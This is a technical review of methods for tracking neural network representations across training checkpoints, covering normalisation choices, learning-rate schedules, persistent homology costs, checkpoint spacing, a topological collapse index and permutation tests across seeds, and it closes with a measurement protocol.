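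Massive activations can also affect comparisons between checkpoints. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders, like those of Bayazit and colleagues, on step 71,000 and the final step of Pythia-1.4B. Only 2.7% of the 50 features that mattered most for reconstructing the activations had a close match when they retrained with another seed. This rose to 93% when they handled the first principal direction separately. Bayazit and colleagues instead ranked features by their effect on grammar, so their results may not have this problem, but repeating them with new seeds would be a useful check.

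*Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrected its effective dimensions in an erratum because an earlier version had included tokens marking the start or end of a sequence. Leaving these tokens out raised the dimensions, but the pattern of expansion and contraction remained.

### Length, centring and normalisation

Activations can grow and shrink during training because of the optimiser settings. McClendon and colleagues showed this in a 51-million-parameter language model by continuing training with different settings from a checkpoint near peak activation size. Without weight decay, the median activation kept growing. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% at a decreasing one.

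This growth and shrinkage was measured at the token that served as the attention sink, so other tokens may behave differently. But if a whole cloud grew and shrank in this way, the lifetimes of its loops would too. Dividing each cloud's coordinates by the typical distance of its points from their mean removes this effect, and plotting that distance separately shows how much the cloud's size changed.

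Effective rank does not change when all representations grow by the same factor, but it does change when some grow more than others. Computing it again with every representation scaled to the same length shows how much of its change during training comes from this unequal growth.

Centring matters because an uncentred spectrum mixes the spread of the points with their average position. Suppose a cloud of points has a variance of 1 along each of 100 directions, and training moves its mean from the origin to a distance of 10. The uncentred participation ratio falls from 100 to 3.9, while the centred ratio stays at 100 because the points have not moved relative to one another. Reporting the mean's distance from the origin, relative to the spread, reveals such a shift.

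Many language models normalise the last layer's output before predicting the next token, so "last layer" can mean the output before or after this step. In Pythia-160M, the first principal direction held 64% of the variance before normalisation and 6% after it. The normalised output is closer to what determines the model's predictions. Researchers sometimes also standardise each unit, which fails for silent units because their variance is zero.

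### Training mode and the choice of data

Some networks process the same input differently during training and evaluation. Dropout, for example, acts only during training, when it removes some activations and scales up the rest to compensate. If a researcher leaves it on while recording representations, it adds variation in every direction.

The extra variation from dropout can hide compression. Suppose 1,000 units have equal variance and vary independently at first, but later all rise and fall together. Their effective rank falls from 1,000 to 1. If half the activations were dropped during measurement, it would fall only to about 63. Running the same inputs through a checkpoint twice reveals the problem, because without dropout the activations should be identical apart from rounding errors.

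Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, rescales each unit using a mean and a variance. In training mode, these come from the current batch, so an input's representation depends on which other inputs are in the batch. Shuffling the probe inputs between batches reveals this dependence.

In evaluation mode, batch normalization uses running averages of the mean and variance from earlier training batches. With a common setting, each update moves the averages a tenth of the way towards the new batch's values, so after ten updates, values from before those updates still make up about 35% of the average. This delay matters most early in training, when activations change quickly, and could make it look as if training has a distinct early phase when it doesn't. Recomputing the averages from a fixed set of inputs at each checkpoint, without changing the weights, can test for this.

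Whether the probe inputs come from the training data matters more as training continues. A randomly initialised network does not distinguish training examples from new ones, but their representations can diverge later, as they did in the classifier that collapsed only on its training images. Tracking a probe set used in training alongside a held-out set of the same size and source shows when the divergence begins. In language model training, where much of the text appears only once, a passage can also go from unseen to seen partway through the run.

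Some researchers measure whichever training batch is being processed. *NITP* (2026) did this with all the tokens in each batch and found that effective rank under ordinary next-token training fell rapidly and never recovered. Li and colleagues, who used only the final tokens of fixed sequences, found a later expansion. The models also differed, so the choice of data may not explain the disagreement. Measuring the same checkpoints both ways would show whether it does.

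### Warm-up and decay of the learning rate

The learning rate usually changes most at the start and end of training, when many reported phases also occur. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a typical warm-up at 1–5% of pretraining steps. In one common schedule, the rate then stays constant until a rapid decay over the last 10–20%. A late compression could therefore coincide with the decay, just as the early collapse in OLMo-2 and Pythia coincided with the warm-up.

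The learning rate can affect rank. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports higher effective rank at higher learning rates, and *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* finds that the amount of decay changed the rank of the unembedding matrix.

But a phase can coincide with the warm-up without being caused by it. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) finds that the loss surface is sharply curved at first and then flattens, and argues that this is why models need a warm-up. The need for a warm-up and the change in representations could both result from the state of the network early in training.

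Training with two warm-up lengths would help distinguish the explanations. Suppose the learning rate rises linearly to the same peak over 500 steps in one run and 2,000 in another, and the collapse ends at step 500 in the first. In the second run, the collapse should end at step 2,000 if its end depends on the end of the warm-up, at about step 1,000 if it depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, and at step 500 if neither matters.

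To test whether the learning rate schedule causes late compression, researchers can train several copies of a model from one checkpoint in the constant phase, starting the decay at a different step in each copy and leaving one copy without decay. If compression begins whenever the decay does, it is probably an effect of the schedule. McClendon and colleagues used a similar comparison for activation size. The median activation fell even at a constant learning rate, so they could conclude that the schedule strengthened the decline but did not cause it.

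## Cost, checkpoint spacing and statistical tests

Checking a trajectory for these errors takes more probe inputs, checkpoints and training runs. The compute needed for each measurement therefore matters, and it differs a great deal between measures.

### What each measure costs

For a point cloud with N inputs and d units, building the covariance matrix takes about Nd² multiplications, and finding its eigenvalues takes a small multiple of d³. Finding nearest neighbours by comparing every pair of points takes about N²d multiplications.

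The computation required for persistent homology grows fastest with N. Components depend only on pairs of points, and the widely used software described in *Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) finds them with a minimum spanning tree. But to find when a loop fills in, the software must also consider triangles, and N points have N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 of them.

| Measure | Growth | With N = 10,000 and d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
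| Covariance spectrum | Nd² + d³ | 2.4 × 10¹¹ multiplications |
| Nearest neighbours | N²d | 4.1 × 10¹¹ multiplications |
| Loops | N³/6 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ triangles |

The last row only counts the triangles. The program must then simplify a matrix built from them. The worst-case time for this step is cubic in the number of points, edges and triangles (Luo and Nelson, 2021, *Accelerating Iterated Persistent Homology Computations with Warm Starts*).

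Ripser is much faster than that in practice. It recalculates matrix entries as needed instead of storing them, and it skips most loops that form and disappear at the same scale. In Bauer's test on 2,000 points from a 3D scan of a dragon, all but 576 of nearly 1.4 million loops were of this kind. The calculation took 2.4 seconds and used 97 MB of memory on a desktop computer. High-dimensional point clouds may take longer. Luo and Nelson timed Ripser at 0.02 seconds for 400 points from the dragon and 0.03 seconds for only 200 flu gene sequences with 1,173 coordinates each.

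*Computing and Learning on Combinatorial Data* (2025) reports that a version for graphics processors (GPUs) was 5.5 to 31 times faster than Ripser in tests. This speedup helps with detecting loops, but detecting cavities requires tetrahedra, whose number grows as N⁴.

### A run with 154 checkpoints

Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 4,096 units and 154 checkpoints, which gives 4,928 point clouds. With the final token from each of 10,000 probe sequences and 2 bytes per activation, each cloud takes up 82 MB and the whole set about 400 GB. Keeping all 512 tokens of each sequence would take about 207 TB. Keeping only the covariance eigenvalues, at 4 bytes each, would take 81 MB. The checkpoints take up about 2.1 TB.

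Producing the activations takes most of the computing time. Running 5.1 million probe tokens through 6.4 billion weights (excluding the embeddings) takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ multiplications per second would need five or six minutes per checkpoint, or about 14 hours for all the checkpoints. Computing the covariance spectra of all 32 layers takes thousands of times fewer multiplications.

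Finding loops with persistent homology on 2,000 points takes 2.4 seconds per cloud, so the whole run would take a little over three hours. With all 10,000 points it would take 17 days, even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of triangles.

Spectral measures therefore take little enough compute to run while a model trains. According to Biderman and colleagues, each Pythia training step processes about 2.1 million tokens. Training takes roughly three times as much compute per token as running the model, so one pass through the probe set takes about 0.8 times as much compute as a training step. Measuring every 100 steps would slow training by about 1%.

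### Many small samples

*Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology* (Chazal, Fasy and colleagues, 2014) reduces the computation needed for large point clouds by drawing many small subsamples and averaging the results. Fifty subsamples of 500 points contain about 1 billion triangles in total, compared with 167 billion for one cloud of 10,000 points.

Averaging persistence diagrams directly is awkward because the features in different diagrams don't pair up neatly. Chazal and colleagues first turn each diagram into a persistence landscape, a set of curves that are easy to average. Each feature, such as a loop, becomes a tent-shaped curve that spans its lifetime and has a height of half that lifetime. The first curve in the landscape follows the highest tent at each scale.

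The result is an unbiased estimate of the average landscape for clouds of 500 points, but a biased one for the full cloud's landscape. Points in a subsample are further apart, so a ring closes at a larger scale. Subsamples must therefore be the same size at every checkpoint.

More subsamples reduce the variance only up to a point, because they all come from the same probe inputs. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* drew 64 subsamples of 160 points from each cloud of 250. Two such subsamples share about 64% of their points. For a simple measure, such as the average value of one coordinate, their results have a correlation of 160/250 = 0.64. If s² is the variance of one subsample's result, the variance of the average of all 64 is

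s² × (0.64 + 0.36/64) = 0.646s².

The 64 subsamples are therefore worth only about 1.5 independent ones. Treating them as independent would make the standard error about eleven times too small. Malhotra and colleagues avoided this by averaging the 64 results into a single value before testing. The subsamples did not save computing time, since together they contain 17 times as many triangles as the full cloud, but they showed how much the results depended on the choice of prompts.

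### Updating the previous result

Neighbouring checkpoints often have similar point clouds, so reusing work from one checkpoint to the next could save time. Luo and Nelson reused the matrix from the previous calculation, which made some calculations two to three times faster. But on point clouds, starting from scratch with Ripser was faster than updating the matrix. For 200 points on a circle, updating took 0.82 seconds and Ripser took 0.12. Updating also works poorly when the cloud changes a lot.

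*Morse-based Modular Homology for Evolving Simplicial Complexes* (Ouyang, 2025) tracks Betti numbers through small edits to a shape made of triangles or tetrahedra. The program first cancels pairs of cells (points, edges, triangles and so on) that don't affect the Betti numbers. After each edit, it recalculates only the affected columns of the remaining matrix. It rebuilds everything every 32 edits, or sooner if an edit affects too much of the matrix. In one test, an update took 28 milliseconds on average, compared with 410 for a full recalculation.

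Each edit in that test opened or closed one small hole in a surface. During training, nearly every point moves at every step, so changes to a point cloud aren't naturally local.

### A collapse index

*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) keeps its updates local by leaving out most of the changes. The program links each point to its k nearest neighbours, with k fixed for the whole run, and fills in the triangles and tetrahedra. After each epoch, it redraws links only around the points that have moved furthest (between 5% and 50% of the total, depending on the setting).

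This keeps the work predictable, but the links around other points may be out of date. The Betti numbers are exact for the edited graph, but they may be wrong for the current point cloud because the graph can mix neighbourhoods from several epochs. Points would also count as having moved if the whole cloud rotated, even though its shape would be the same.

Kalinowski combines the results into a collapse index, intended to rise before a network's representations lose their structure and its performance drops:

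0.05(Δβ₀ + Δβ₁ + Δβ₂) + 0.3χ − 0.4R + 0.15B.

The first three terms are the decreases in the Betti numbers since the previous epoch. Instability, χ, measures how much the set of cells left after cancellation has changed. R is the typical number of links between a loop and the nearest edit. B is the share of matrix columns that the update had to touch.

Kalinowski set the weights by intuition. The Betti numbers, which describe the shape itself, have only 15% of the total weight, and the other 85% goes to quantities that depend on how much the program edited and where. The average distance that points moved would be a useful control and is much simpler to calculate.

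The index also can't be computed live in this form, because Kalinowski standardises each component using its mean and standard deviation over the whole run, which aren't known until training ends. A live version would have to use only past epochs, and its warnings might come at different times.

### How much warning does it give?

Kalinowski fine-tuned three small language models for 30 epochs, with three seeds, to judge how similar two sentences are. On average, the index changed 1.4 epochs before IsoScore, a measure of how evenly variance is spread across directions. With one measurement per epoch, that is a lead of one or two measurements.

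The table compares the index with later performance. If the index works as a warning, the correlation should be negative. The ranges cover four layers.

| Model | Average correlation | Average lead (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| sbert-base | −0.58 to −0.06 | 4.4 to 5.6 |
| allMini-base | −0.43 to −0.15 | 4.0 to 5.5 |
| bert-base | 0.31 to 0.59 | 2.7 to 3.2 |

For bert-base, the correlation has the wrong sign, so a rise in the index tended to precede better performance. Kalinowski attributes the positive average lead for this model to a few outlier settings.

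The leads for the other two models are probably overstated, because Kalinowski tried several lags and kept the one with the best correlation. Such a search can produce an apparent lead even between unrelated curves. Of the seven strongest results listed for these two models, six have a lead of 6 epochs, which suggests that 6 was the largest lag tried. For each model and layer, the listed result was also the best of 30 combinations of k and the share of points updated.

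The learning rate was constant at 0.001, so a schedule cannot have caused the changes. But this is 20 to 50 times the rates commonly recommended for fine-tuning BERT models, so some of the damage may be specific to such large updates. The amount of warning can also depend on the learning rate. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a curvature signal preceded grokking by 95% of the time to grokking at a learning rate of 0.00003, but by only 24% at 0.003.

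Kalinowski also trained models from scratch to represent dated facts, such as political events. The index led IsoScore in only 30% of these experiments and was about level with it in another 40%.

These results show that the index can change before a spectral measure does in some fine-tuning runs, but not that it would work as an early warning. Testing that would require a fixed alarm threshold, a count of false alarms in healthy runs and a comparison with held-out loss.

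Van der Wal and colleagues assigned each Pythia checkpoint to one of five states based on its weights, then predicted final accuracy from how often each state occurred. For the ten runs with 410 million parameters, these frequencies explained 99% of the variation in accuracy. But the prediction became reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computation by stopping a bad run.

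### What happens between saves

A measure can't detect an event that begins and ends between two checkpoints. The gap between Pythia's checkpoints doubles each time until step 512, and is always 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onwards. A 300-step event that starts at a random time after step 1,000 has a 70% chance of falling entirely between two checkpoints.

This is unfortunate because Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy begins to improve at around step 1,000. They also cite earlier work in which several kinds of circuit (groups of components that carry out a particular operation) appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Pythia has only five checkpoints in that range, including both ends.

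Researchers often use even fewer checkpoints. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) mostly used Pythia steps 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and the last interval covers 63% of training. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used 18 checkpoints, but only two came after step 50,000. With so few late checkpoints, researchers can see broad trends but can't date a late transition accurately.

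Uneven checkpoint spacing can also create an apparent trend. Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the representations at each checkpoint and measured the angle between the classifiers from consecutive checkpoints. The angle rose until about step 1,000, levelled off and later fell. They note that it roughly followed the learning rate. But early in training, each gap between checkpoints is twice as long as the one before, so the angle could rise even if the representations were changing at a constant speed.

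Dividing by the number of steps doesn't always correct for this. If a representation keeps changing direction at random, the distance it covers grows with the square root of the gap between checkpoints, so a gap ten times as long gives a measured speed about a third as high. Comparing speeds is safest when the gaps are equal, which for Pythia means using only the checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards.

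### When a change looks sudden

On a logarithmic time axis from step 1 to step 143,000, the first 1,000 steps take up 58% of the width, although they are only 0.7% of training. The last 43,000 steps, or 30% of training, take up 3%. A measure that rises linearly would therefore look almost flat for most of the plot and then rise steeply at the right-hand edge. A fall that is over by step 100 would look gradual, stretching across more than a third of the plot. Plotting each trajectory on both linear and logarithmic axes makes these distortions easy to notice.

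The choice of score can have a similar effect. Suppose a model must get five tokens right to answer a question, and its accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If the errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the gain near the end. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes an earlier finding in which a jump came largely from an all-or-nothing score and became smooth with a continuous one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that changes in a model's behaviour and changes inside it need not be simultaneous or equally abrupt.

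The number of transitions counted also depends on checkpoint spacing. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) detects transitions from the change in class separability between one epoch and the next, and relates their number to final accuracy. If the threshold for that change is fixed, measuring twice per epoch could split one large change into two that are each too small to count.

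### One run is one observation

In a run with 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, the observations are not independent, because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. If a measure has no overall trend and neighbouring values have a correlation of r, then n values estimate its average about as precisely as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent values would. With r = 0.95, 143 checkpoints are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. Trends make the problem worse, because two measures that both rise during training will be correlated even if they are unconnected.

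Repeating the run with a new seed gives a new observation if the seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the data. But a few seeds may not show the full range of outcomes. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten runs of a 410-million-parameter model were outliers, and a random sample of three of those runs would have a 47% chance of including neither.

The number of seeds also limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. The test randomly reassigns whole runs to conditions and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are 20 possible assignments, and swapping the two labels leaves the size of the difference unchanged. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, however large the effect. With four runs per condition the minimum is about 0.03, and with five it is about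 0.008.

Malhotra and colleagues had three runs for each of three training objectives, so there are 1,680 ways to assign the runs to objectives. They put the smallest possible p-value at about 0.0006. But their statistic treats the objectives alike, so all six ways of relabelling the true groups give the same result, and the smallest possible value is about 0.004. This doesn't affect their conclusion, because their p-values were close to 1.

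### Shuffling the checkpoints

If a test shuffles the order of checkpoints from a single run, as Malhotra and colleagues did, ordinary convergence is enough to produce a significant result. The null hypothesis is that every order is equally likely, which is unlikely to hold for any trained network because the order reflects how training moved the weights.

Even a gradual slowdown would pass the test. If a representation moves in a straight line and its speed falls steadily to zero, 56% of the movement happens in the first third of training. Shuffling the checkpoints makes the path jump back and forth between early and late states, which lowers that share to about 33% when there are many checkpoints.

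A better null hypothesis for a claimed peak is a smooth decline. The researcher fits a curve without a peak to the measured speeds, simulates runs by adding random variation of the size seen between seeds, and counts how often they produce a peak at least as large as the real one. This test needs several seeds, because a single run can't be used to estimate how much the speeds vary between seeds.

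### A measurement protocol

Many of these problems become less serious if researchers make the main choices before they look at the results. A short protocol could be:

1. Choose a held-out probe set and the tokens to keep, and use them at every checkpoint. Repeat the analysis with half the inputs to check for sample-size bias.
2. Name the layers, and say whether the activations come from before or after normalisation.
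3. Choose one main measure and write down its formula, including any centring, scaling and removal of outliers. Track held-out loss and the average movement of the points for comparison.
4. Space checkpoints evenly within each period of interest, with gaps no longer than a quarter of the shortest event that matters. If a first run suggests where to look, save more often there in new runs and test the claim on those.
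5. Train at least five seeds per condition when comparing two conditions, and treat each run as one observation.
6. Define a change point in numbers. For example, it could be the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which the measure differs from its average over the previous five by more than three times the standard deviation between seeds. Apply the same rule to control runs and report how often it gives a false alarm.
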